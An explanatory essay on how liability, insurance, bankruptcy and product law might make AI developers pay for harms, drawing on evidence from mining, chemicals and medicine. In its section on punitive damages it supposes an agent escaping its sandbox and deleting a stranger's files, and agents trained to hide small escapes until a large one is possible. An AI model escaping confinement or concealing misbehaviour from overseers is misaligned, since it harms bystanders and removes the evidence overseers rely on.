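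The order in which creditors are paid matters more to people with unsettled claims than the cause of the bankruptcy. Under American law, filing for bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against the company. Lenders with collateral are paid first from its value. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' fees, are also paid before ordinary debts, as are certain wages and taxes. Injured people usually come after all of these, as unsecured creditors alongside suppliers and landlords. If $20 million were left for unsecured creditors who were owed $100 million, a family with a $5 million claim would receive $1 million.

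Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. On December 2, the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) announced the winning bids. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

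The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, a family generally won't be able to sue the new owner over what the old one did. That protection raises the sale price, which helps creditors as a group. The new owner would be liable for any harm it causes, but if it owns little besides the platform, the next family to sue could have the same trouble collecting.

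Families may have other sources of money, such as the company's liability insurance. The families who sued Character.AI also sued Google, a much richer company that had rehired Character.AI's two founders. Google joined the January settlements in principle, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). The public doesn't know how much each company agreed to pay.

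### Would insurance work?

A company with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance. In the first example, there is a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss, so full cover would cost at least $20 million. Without insurance, the developer's expected loss is only $2 million. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that otherwise fall on other people.

Lawmakers could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. The developer would then have to count the whole expected harm when it decides whether to launch. If the insurer can check that the developer has taken the $5 million precaution, it can lower the premium from $20 million to $10 million in return, and the developer will take the precaution. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays the same and the developer saves nothing by being careful. Shavell points out that compulsory cover could then make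 developers less careful, because an uninsured developer at least risks its own $100 million.

Unlike a court, an insurer can inspect a developer before anything goes wrong, so hindsight doesn't affect its judgement, and it can come back every year. It could ask for the results of tests on drug interactions and refuse cover until the developer had run them. But insurers often struggle to price precautions that are hard to prove in court. An inspection would be less likely to reveal, for example, that a data filter had thrown out tables nobody knew were missing.

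It is uncertain whether insurers would offer enough cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower. The next month it reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Insurers worry more about a flaw in a popular model producing thousands of claims at once than about one expensive accident, because they normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year.

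Others are selling cover for AI risks. Munich Re has insured against AI errors since 2018, and in 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance with a safety standard and audits for AI agents. These products may suit a chatbot that misquotes prices, but they are much too small for a catastrophe. In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said he understood that the largest insurance policies cover about $10 billion. American regulators use a value of $10 million per life in their calculations, so a policy of that size would pay for about a thousand deaths.

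A law that let only wealthy companies build powerful models would exclude some companies unnecessarily. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage, but with such a low probability that the expected harm is only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out a small company that could pay $100,000 a year for insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) repeats the warning for both asset requirements and compulsory insurance. For AI, such rules would also protect the largest developers from competition.

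### Bonds, parents and investors

A bond works like a deposit. The company sets money aside, or pays a financial firm to guarantee it, and the state uses that money if the company fails to pay. The bond doesn't need to cover the whole harm to change the company's behaviour. In the first example, the developer would take the $5 million precaution under strict liability if it stood to lose a little over $500 million, so a bond of about $400 million on top of its own assets would be nearly enough. But that is four times what the company is worth, and a guarantor would want to know a lot about the company's safety before guaranteeing that much.

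Texas could ask for oil well bonds of between $25,000 and $250,000 because every well eventually needs plugging and engineers know roughly what that costs. Nobody can say what an AI accident will cost, so a bond seems most useful for harms that are fairly predictable and moderately sized, such as the claims that remain when a company like Character.AI closes.

Courts can also sometimes hold a company's owners liable, and the owners may have more money than the company. American law normally protects shareholders, including parent companies, from liability for a corporation's debts. Judges make exceptions, known as piercing the corporate veil, mainly when the owners have abused the corporate form. Shavell argues that extending liability reduces risk if the extra defendants have assets to lose and can control what the company does. Akey and Appel's results support his argument in the case of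 parent companies. A large firm that puts its riskiest AI research in a subsidiary clearly meets both conditions.

Whether ordinary investors should pay is a harder question. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making every shareholder pay a proportionate part of any damages the company can't cover. An investor with a tenth of the shares would owe a tenth of the shortfall. This would make shares in a reckless developer less attractive, which is the purpose. It would work best for AI start-ups with a few large backers, who often sit on the board and can ask about safety. Someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund can't supervise the company. Shares might also end up with owners whom courts can't reach, such as foreign funds or shell companies.

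Making lenders pay for a company's accidents can make the company less careful. The economist Rohan Pitchford argued in 1995 that a lender who may have to pay for accidents will charge the company more interest. The company pays that interest only if it survives, so it has less to lose from an accident. A milder reform would rank injured people ahead of secured lenders in bankruptcy. Lenders would still charge more interest, but they could lose no more than they had lent.

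### The nuclear industry's pool

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies would not build nuclear power plants because no insurer would cover the worst accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has extended several times since. It now provides two layers of money:

- The operator of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance for its site.
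- If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments, regardless of whose reactor failed.

Together these come to roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. In return, the operators owe nothing above the total. Congress has promised only to consider what to do about the rest.

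The second layer gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspect plants and report privately to the operators' chief executives. The political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) described the operators as "hostages of each other". But the pool doesn't fully explain their cooperation, because they had other reasons for it, especially the fear that one more accident would close the whole industry.

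In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed adapting this system to frontier AI, with strict but limited liability for the developer and compulsory insurance. An AI pool would help with the many-hands problem in one respect, because a developer's engineers could recognize a rival's risky shortcuts that no judge or insurer would notice. But AI developers compete much more directly than electric utilities, and they won't readily show one another their models. There are also far fewer AI developers than reactors. If five developers each promised $2 billion, the pool would hold $10 billion, no more than Weil thought one insurance policy could cover.

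The cap is the more serious weakness. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion, more than ten times the American pool. Under the Act, an operator has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond its own contribution, and the public in effect insures the operator against that excess for free. No accident has reached the second layer. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

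### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

These remedies are all ways to find more money to pay for a disaster. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay before one happens. When an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster the developer risked. Weil would combine this with compulsory insurance.

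In the interview, Weil imagines a system that could have killed a million people, with a probability of 0.01%, or caused human extinction, with a probability of 0.0001%. The first risk amounts to 100 deaths on average, or $1 billion at $10 million per death. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the second risk amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, or $80 billion, even without counting future generations.

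A court would spread this sum over the smaller accidents for which people can sue. If a system like this has a 10% chance of causing such an accident, the damages for each accident have to be ten times the expected harm, or $10 billion for the first risk alone. The developer then expects to pay $1 billion, which equals the expected harm to everyone else. Weil would apply only ordinary damages to harms that a company can insure. He would start by assuming that the limit on what a company can insure is low, perhaps $10 billion, and raise it for a developer that proves it can buy more cover.

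Juries would have to estimate these probabilities after hearing experts who disagree deeply. Weil doesn't think the estimates need to be accurate, since a developer considering a risky release responds to the average award it expects. Errors would do little harm unless they consistently leaned in one direction. Such a bias seems likely given how strongly hindsight affected the mock jurors in the flood experiment, although these jurors would be judging a disaster that hadn't happened.

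Current law is a bigger obstacle. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and Weil wants them without either. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If a near miss injured one person who was owed $1 million, punitive damages would usually have to be less than $10 million. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) gives Weil's proposal limited support. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage, but that defendant had acted in bad faith. Weil expects his version would probably need legislation.

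The proposal can also run into the problem it is meant to solve. If the chance of a smaller accident is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10, the damages for the first risk rise to $1 trillion, which almost no company could pay. Damages for near misses can deter companies only if near misses are fairly common compared with disasters. Weil accepts that his scheme would work poorly if catastrophes come without warning, or if the people running AI companies expect them to.

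Another objection is that companies would prevent the small incidents that reveal a danger without reducing the danger itself. Suppose an agent escapes from its sandbox and deletes a stranger's files, and the court adds $10 billion to the damages because the same behaviour could have shut down a power grid. The developer then has a very strong reason to prevent small, visible escapes. It might make agents less inclined to escape, or it might just train them not to delete files, or not to act until an escape would achieve something large. Training of the second kind could be much cheaper, and it would leave regulators and researchers with less evidence that anything was wrong.

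Weil agrees that this could happen, and proposes that the court base punitive damages on how far the measures that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. The damages should be high if the developer could have avoided the accident only by making its agents safer in general, and low if a superficial fix would have been enough. The developer would then gain little by applying a superficial fix.

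That is a sensible way to direct the incentive, but it requires a court to know which fixes are superficial, and AI researchers often can't tell. It also doesn't address developers that conceal accidents. An accident is harder to conceal when it hurts someone outside the company, as Weil's scheme requires, because the victim knows that something happened. But she may not know that an AI system caused it, and with $10 billion at stake the developer would have little reason to tell her.

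## What happened to safety in other industries when liability changed?

No court has tried Weil's scheme, and AI liability law is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. Other industries have a longer record. Over the past century, American legislators and judges changed who pays for injuries in coal mines, factories, chemical plants and hospitals. These changes often applied to some states or patients and not others, creating natural experiments in which researchers can compare the two groups.

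The ideal study would measure both how much a company spent on safety and how many people it then hurt. Hardly any researchers have had data on both, so most count deaths, spills, lawsuits or patents and infer what companies probably did.

### Why deaths rose in coal mines and fell in factories

Workers' compensation made employers pay far more for accidents than they had under the fault rules it replaced. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) estimates that under the old rules, the family of a worker killed on the job received an average of about half a year of his earnings, including the many families who got nothing. Under the new laws, most states gave families payments worth roughly two to eight years' earnings. If liability prevents accidents, an increase this large should have prevented some.

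Deaths in coal mines rose after liability laws changed. Price Fishback compared the 23 leading coal states between 1903 and 1930, allowing for coal prices, strikes, cutting machines and state mining rules. Death rates were 28% higher under workers' compensation laws and 20% higher under employers' liability laws, an earlier reform that kept the fault rule but removed some of the employer's defences. A 20% rise meant about one extra death a year for every 965 miners. Another economist, Buffum, found increases of 19% and 25% in his own sample. Because deaths rose under both kinds of law, the cause was more likely the extra money for injured miners than the end of the fault rule itself.

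Fishback and Kantor attribute the increase in roof falls after workers' compensation to how miners were paid. Mine owners paid by the ton, so a miner who stopped to prop up the roof lost income. Under the old rules he had a strong reason to stop anyway, because if the roof fell on him, a court would probably call him careless and award him little or nothing. Workers' compensation removed that reason, so miners worked faster and more roofs fell. The owners now had more reason to prevent this, and some added safety training and first-aid teams. But a foreman could spend a whole day walking through a mine to visit sixty men, and the owners paid the claims because hiring enough supervisors would have cost more.

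A factory foreman could check on sixty men in about two hours, or watch them all from a catwalk. His employer could also put a guard over a blade, which protects even a careless worker. Chelius, who studied 26 states from 1900 to 1940, found that deaths from machinery fell after both kinds of reform. This result is less certain than the one for coal, because Buffum reanalysed the data using other methods and found a smaller fall that could have been due to chance. However, he did find that railroad accidents declined after a 1906 federal law weakened the railroads' legal defences.

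The two findings are consistent if both employers and workers can prevent accidents. Each takes more care when they bear more of the loss, as companies that share a loss do. Moving part of the loss from the worker to the employer therefore makes the employer more careful and the worker less careful. Accidents become rarer if the employer's added care prevents more of them than the worker's reduced care causes, as seems to have happened in factories, and more common if the reverse is true.

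Newer data suggest that workers' compensation reduces deaths by giving employers a reason to improve safety. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of American households with a new federal count of deaths at work. They estimated that the death rate would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation, because employers would no longer be trying to avoid higher insurance premiums. The main weakness is that every state already had workers' compensation by 1982. Viscusi and Moore had to infer what would happen without it from differences in how generous the benefits were, and generous states may be safer for other reasons. Their estimate doesn't contradict Fishback's, because it covers many kinds of job, most of them easier to supervise than a miner working alone underground.

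Most modern studies find more non-fatal injuries where workers' compensation benefits are higher, but some of the increase comes from workers reporting injuries they previously would not have reported. Counting deaths avoids this problem. Safety+Health's *Study finds inverse relationship between injury, fatality rates* describes research in which states with low benefits tended to have fewer recorded injuries and more deaths.

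Employers can also cut their premiums without making anyone safer. In *The Wages of Irregular Tasks*, Makowsky and Bacon (2023) looked at federal investigations of workplace accidents and found signs that firms file dangerous jobs under safer-sounding titles when insurance becomes more expensive. An AI developer could similarly understate its risk by telling its insurer that customers use its model mainly for drafting emails.

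In the pharmacy case, the pharmacy is a better match for the miners than the engineers are, because it controls local details, such as the medical filter, that the developer can't easily inspect. The engineers have little in common with the miners, since engineering work is unlikely to injure them. If the law made only the developer pay, the pharmacy would have less reason to look after the filter, and more patients might get hurt. Fishback and Kantor argue that the miners were no worse off, because they chose to trade some safety for higher earnings, but the patients would not have made such a choice.

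### Strict liability for toxic waste

Superfund, a 1980 federal law, makes polluters pay to clean up the country's most contaminated sites even if no one proves they were careless. Most states then passed smaller versions of it for other sites, but some required proof of negligence. The number of states with strict liability, which requires no such proof, had reached 27 by 1987 and 40 by 1995. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) used this variation to study the number of people injured by chemical spills at fixed plants in each state each year from 1987 to 1995.

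States with strict liability recorded more than twice as many injuries as states with similar industries that relied on negligence. When Alberini and Austin accounted for lasting differences between states, the gap shrank to about 40%.

The states that adopted strict liability tended to be those that already had many spills and injuries. Once the model accounted for this, the result reversed, and strict liability seemed to cut injuries by about half, although a general upward trend in the same model offset part of that. A separate check on the strict-liability states alone showed a slower decline of roughly 10% over five years. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 2001), a version of the same paper, reports that releases also became less frequent, again only after allowing for which states adopted the rule.

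The estimated effect of strict liability changes from harmful to helpful with the statistical method, so the result deserves caution. The method works only if the factors that predict a state's adoption of the law affect later injuries only through the law. That is hard to believe of past spills, because a factory with leaking tanks last year may well have them this year. The state laws also came on top of Superfund, so the study can't show what strict liability does when companies face it for the first time.

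The results by plant size fit the evidence that companies move dangerous work to firms that can't pay. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of large plants. In strict-liability states, they rose with the number of plants with fewer than 20 employees, and the number of large plants made no detectable difference. Alberini and Austin recall that in 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two former Allied employees. By the time regulators fined that company $3.8 million for contamination, it was worth $32.

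The study counted injuries partly because companies' safety spending is not public. It therefore can't distinguish a company that bought better tanks from one that stopped handling the chemical.

### Patients who cannot sue

In medicine, researchers can observe many precautions directly because hospitals record the tests they order. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied the US military's health system during a period when service members could not sue over negligent care from military doctors on a base. Their families and military retirees could sue over the same care, and any patient the military sent to a civilian hospital could sue over negligent care there.

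Military and civilian hospitals differ in many other ways, so Frakes and Gruber also compared the care of family members, who can sue in both places. Suppose, with invented figures, that treating service members costs $900 on a base and $1,000 outside, while treating family members costs $950 and $1,000. The family members' $50 gap must come from something other than the right to sue. Subtracting it from the service members' $100 gap leaves $50, or 5%, as the effect of being unable to sue. Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of several base hospitals, which sent service members to civilian hospitals where they could sue.

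Both methods showed that patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less care. According to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, the records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. There was no sign in deaths or hospital readmissions that these patients did worse. The threat of a lawsuit apparently made doctors order more tests without making patients noticeably safer.

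Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a fixed salary, and service members are healthier than most patients, so the effect might differ at other hospitals. Deaths and readmissions are also crude measures, and may not reflect harm from a tumour that a doctor overlooks and someone else finds years later. The subtraction works only if the difference between military and civilian care is the same for service members and their families. That difference can be considerable. *Public and Private Options in Practice*, a study of childbirth by Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, found notably better outcomes off base.

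A family member who sues over treatment on a military base sues the government, and the doctor doesn't pay. But a committee then decides whether each doctor was negligent, and a finding of negligence goes into a national data bank that future employers may consult (Stankus, 2009, *Understanding Medical Liability In Military Medicine*). The comparison on bases is therefore mostly between no liability and liability of the organization with a permanent record for the individual. Doctors still ordered extra tests even though they wouldn't have to pay. It seems that making the organization pay instead of the doctor won't end defensive work if staff still fear for their careers, although nobody has tested how much of the effect comes from the data bank.

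### The hospital that admitted its mistakes

The University of Michigan's hospitals did much more to make the organization answerable. From 2001, they told patients about medical errors and offered them compensation. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (2010) compares the hospitals' records from 1995 to 2007, before and after the change.

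| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits or stays, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits or stays, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

After a Michigan hospital began telling patients about its mistakes, its average monthly liability cost, relative to the number of patients, fell by 59%. This is reassuring for any company that is thinking of doing the same and worried about more lawsuits. But the study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan towards the end of the period.

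The study also didn't count injuries. If doctors made as many mistakes as before, the programme made each one cheaper for the hospital, which on its own would weaken the hospital's incentive to prevent them. The hospital may have benefited more from hearing about mistakes sooner than from the savings. Research on error reporting makes this plausible, but claims data can't confirm it.

Michigan's arrangement would be hard to copy where doctors are independent contractors. Michigan's doctors work for the health system, which has its own insurance company and often accepts legal responsibility itself. Doctors there who admit an error are therefore less likely to be sued personally, and the hospital can make an offer without negotiating with several insurers. An AI developer resembles Michigan in this respect, because most of the people who build its model are its employees. The comparison fails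 when a developer and a pharmacy blame each other, because they are separate organizations.

Evidence from Britain, where National Health Service hospitals pay for their doctors' negligence, is less encouraging. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Winn of risk-management standards for maternity units. Over ten years, obstetrics and gynaecology fell from 28% to 16% of negligence claims, but Winn found no evidence that the standards had directly affected the number or severity of claims.

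### Does liability stop companies inventing things?

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage useful innovation. Research on ordinary products only partially supports this. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) summarizes a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore of large American firms in the 1980s. Firms that spent more on liability insurance also tended to spend more on research and development, possibly because they were designing safer products. But the study compared different firms at one point in time, and a company that invents risky products would need both more research and more insurance even if neither caused the other.

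Galasso and Luo found better evidence in 2017 from states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Patenting of medical devices fell as a result. Doctors who expect fewer lawsuits have less reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries, so manufacturers have less reason to invent it. Holding the pharmacy liable could similarly increase demand for safer models, even if nobody could sue the developer.

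Implants are the main case in which liability clearly reduced innovation. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek the polymer it used. A maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and patients sued its suppliers. DuPont and other large suppliers had many safer customers and earned only a small part of their revenue from implants, so a number of them stopped selling materials to makers of any kind of implant.

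Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the rest. Patients might also have lost faith in implants, so the researchers compared American firms with foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which suggests that difficulty getting materials caused much of the decline. The suppliers' patenting hardly changed.

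In 1998 Congress limited the liability of suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at no less than $4.1 billion a year, but they didn't subtract the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, and the resemblance is close. A developer of a general-purpose model may earn very little from medical customers. If courts made it pay for everything those customers did with the model, it might bar medical uses and keep the rest of its business, leaving the pharmacy with a worse model or none. Capping the developer's liability would reduce that risk. However, DuPont sold a plain material and had told device makers that testing the implants was their job, whereas an AI developer decides how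 its model answers medical questions. A full exemption like the one Congress gave suppliers would protect the company that lost the drug tables.

### What manufacturers do once someone sues them

Suing the manufacturer itself has milder effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, first circulated in 2024 and published in 2026) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm faced a major group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new device of that type. Rivals making the same type of device slowed down about half as much. The firms did not slow down in other product areas, and they kept filing patents. New devices returned to their earlier rate starting around the second year after the lawsuits ended.

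A firm might delay a safer design because a court could take the redesign as proof that the old one was defective. California limits the use of such evidence, but the rules vary by state, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that firms do worry about this. A lawsuit over an unsafe product may therefore delay its replacement for years.

The replacements do seem to be safer. Devices that firms introduced during or after the lawsuits had fewer reports of death and injury, and these made up a smaller share of all the reports about them. Nobody knows how many patients used each device, so part of the fall could reflect lower sales, or doctors choosing other products for their sickest patients. Galasso and Luo therefore also searched the wording of patents for inventions related to safety, and found that lawsuits led firms to file more of them. A patent isn't a budget, but this is one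 of the few attempts to observe a company's investment in safety directly. (Akey and Appel's finding that protected parent companies' plants apparently bought less pollution equipment is another.)

The most useful evidence for AI policy comes from a change in how the FDA handled reports of device failures. The FDA normally publishes these reports, and lawyers search them for cases. Between 1999 and 2019, it let makers of about 100 types of device file summary reports instead, and it kept those in a separate database that collected 5.8 million reports and was closed to the public. Reports made lawsuits more likely only when they were public. No liability rule can do much about harms that claimants never hear about.

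Publicity can also encourage safety innovation without any change in the law. In a 2021 study, Galasso and Luo found that after news organizations covered accidents in which CT scanners harmed patients, the whole scanner industry innovated more, especially in features that reduce the risk from radiation. Liability does not explain all of this increase, because hospitals that had read the news would have wanted safer scanners anyway.

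### How well do these comparisons fit AI?

| Industry | What changed | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mining, 1903–1930 | Employers paid for injuries regardless of fault | Deaths | 28% higher |
| Work with machinery, 1900–1940 | The same | Deaths | Lower, though one reanalysis was inconclusive |
| All kinds of work, 1982 | Some states had more generous workers' compensation | Deaths | Would be over 20% higher without the system |
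| Hazardous chemicals, 1987–1995 | States adopted strict liability for clean-up | Injuries from spills | About half as many, but only in one type of model |
| Military medicine, 2003–2013 | Some patients couldn't sue | Amount of care; health | 5% less care, 22% less testing, no clear harm |
| Michigan hospitals, 1995–2007 | The hospital admitted errors and offered to pay | Claims and costs | 36% fewer claims, 65% fewer lawsuits; no data on injuries |
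| Large manufacturers, 1980s | Some firms paid more for liability insurance | Research spending | Higher where insurance cost more |
| Medical implants, 1985–1995 | Patients sued the makers' suppliers | Patents | 36% lower than for other devices |
| Medical devices, 1995–2020 | Patients sued the makers | New products; safety | New products about 40% less likely during lawsuits; later ones apparently safer |
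| CT scanners | News coverage of accidents | Innovation | More, especially to limit radiation |

AI developers change their products much faster than companies in any of these industries. The device lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and a developer may replace its model several times in one year. By the time a court decides whether the pharmacy's assistant was defective, nobody may be using that model. The developer would have to act on the lawsuits it expects, because verdicts would come too late to guide it. But it can often correct a bad answer within days, while a device maker may have to redesign an implant and seek approval again. Delaying a fix for years to avoid creating evidence would also make little sense for a product that changes every few months. The 40% slowdown is therefore probably a poor guide to AI, and Michigan's quick offers of compensation may be a better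 model than a long trial.

These industries differ from AI in how easily people can see harms and risks. When a mine roof fell on someone, it was clear who had been hurt and which company employed him. A patient harmed by a chatbot may not know what caused her illness, so the workplace studies probably overstate what liability would achieve for AI, and the hidden device reports are a closer match. Inside the company, though, a developer's managers can check code and test results more easily than mine managers could check a mine. The factories are therefore a better guide than the mines to how the developer's own staff would respond, at least for risks that managers know to look for. AI tests are also visible, as extra medical tests are, so a developer that fears lawsuits could easily run many tests that look good in court but find very little.

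All the studies rely on harms that happen often enough to count. They are most relevant to an error like the ibuprofen answer, which a popular assistant might repeat thousands of times. Even chemical spills were nearly too irregular to study. A state averaged 13 injuries a year, with a standard deviation of 54, so a few very bad years account for much of the total. No data set of this kind could show whether liability reduces the chance of an engineered pandemic.

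The implant suppliers are the closest comparison, because they feared unpredictable losses far larger than their earnings from implants. They responded by leaving the market, which was possible because the danger came from one group of customers. An AI developer could likewise refuse to serve pharmacies. But to avoid the risk of an agent breaking out during its own tests, it would have to change how it runs the tests or not build the agent.

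## What do courts and legislatures now do about AI harms?

Nobody has measured how liability affects AI developers, but judges and legislators are already choosing rules for them. The European Union has gone furthest, with a product law that takes effect on December 9, 2026. The United States Congress has several bills and drafts to choose from but has passed none, so American claimants still depend on state law and on judges who apply old rules to chatbots.

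### Europe's new product law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985, which legislators wrote with physical goods in mind. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It takes effect through each member state's national law and applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity.

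An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Four rules make this easier to prove:

- If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds.
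- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the product was defective and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

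The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

If the pharmacy patient lived in France, she could ask a court for the developer's test results, and she wouldn't need to find out that an engineer had discarded the drug tables. A pharmacy that puts its own name on the assistant probably counts as its manufacturer, and the developer as the maker of a component. She could recover her full loss from either company.

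A developer that withholds its test results now risks losing the case because of it, but one that never kept records is in a better position, because a court can't order it to disclose evidence it doesn't have. The directive therefore only partly removes the incentive strict liability creates to make harm hard to trace.

The patient would face another difficulty, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The developer could argue that information also caused the patient's injury. She would reply that software had generated the answer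 for her, with its medical filter switched off. Her argument seems better, since the directive would otherwise do little about chatbots, but national courts will have to decide.

Under the directive, a company also isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The defence gives developers less reason to invent new safety techniques than they would have under full strict liability.

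Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm) and damage to private property or data.

### The directive that Europe dropped

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept national rules that require proof of fault, but it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

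In October 2026, the European Parliament split over whether to revive it, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants AI companies to be liable like any other manufacturer, and said nobody calls a phone charger "innovative" when it explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law regulating AI systems, and needs less regulation.

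The new product law already covers AI that physically injures a consumer, so the phone charger is not van Sparrentak's best example. Her case is stronger when she asks for a law that also covers testing and development. OpenAI never put the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face on the market, so a law about marketed products would not cover it. Kokalari is right that the AI Act gives companies a reason to be careful, since regulators can fine them for breaking it. But the fines go to the state, and the Act gives injured people no right to compensation.

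German courts have applied older laws to false AI answers. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court considered a complaint by an association of doctors that one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, was medically wrong about penis enlargement surgery. The court refused to order Google to stop showing the summary because it did not think the summary was false when read as a whole. But it accepted that a dominant search engine could break competition law by showing false summaries. The same month, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after Grok made a false claim about how a campaign group was funded. In both cases the claimants asked the court to stop a statement, not to award compensation for an injury. Such an order can correct one answer quickly, but it gives a company little reason to look for other false answers.

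### Is a chatbot a product?

American judges have also distinguished products from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey used to help decide whom to release before trial was not a product under state law.

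*Garcia v. Character Technologies* had the opposite result. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue most of her claims over her son's suicide. The judge accepted that the Character.AI app could be a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app's design rather than its expressive content. One alleged defect was that the app did not properly check users' ages.

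The ruling helped claimants, but other courts don't have to follow it. One trial judge made it before hearing any evidence. Garcia would still have had to prove that the app was defective and that the defect contributed to her son's death. The case settled before a jury could decide either question or an appeals court could review the ruling.

Design and content would also be hard to separate in the pharmacy case, because the assistant's answer is what hurt the patient. Her lawyers would do better to challenge the missing filter and the two-sentence limit, which are clearly design features, than the answer itself.

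### "The AI did it"

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to Jake Moffatt, whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline negligent, without requiring Moffatt to identify an employee who had made a mistake.

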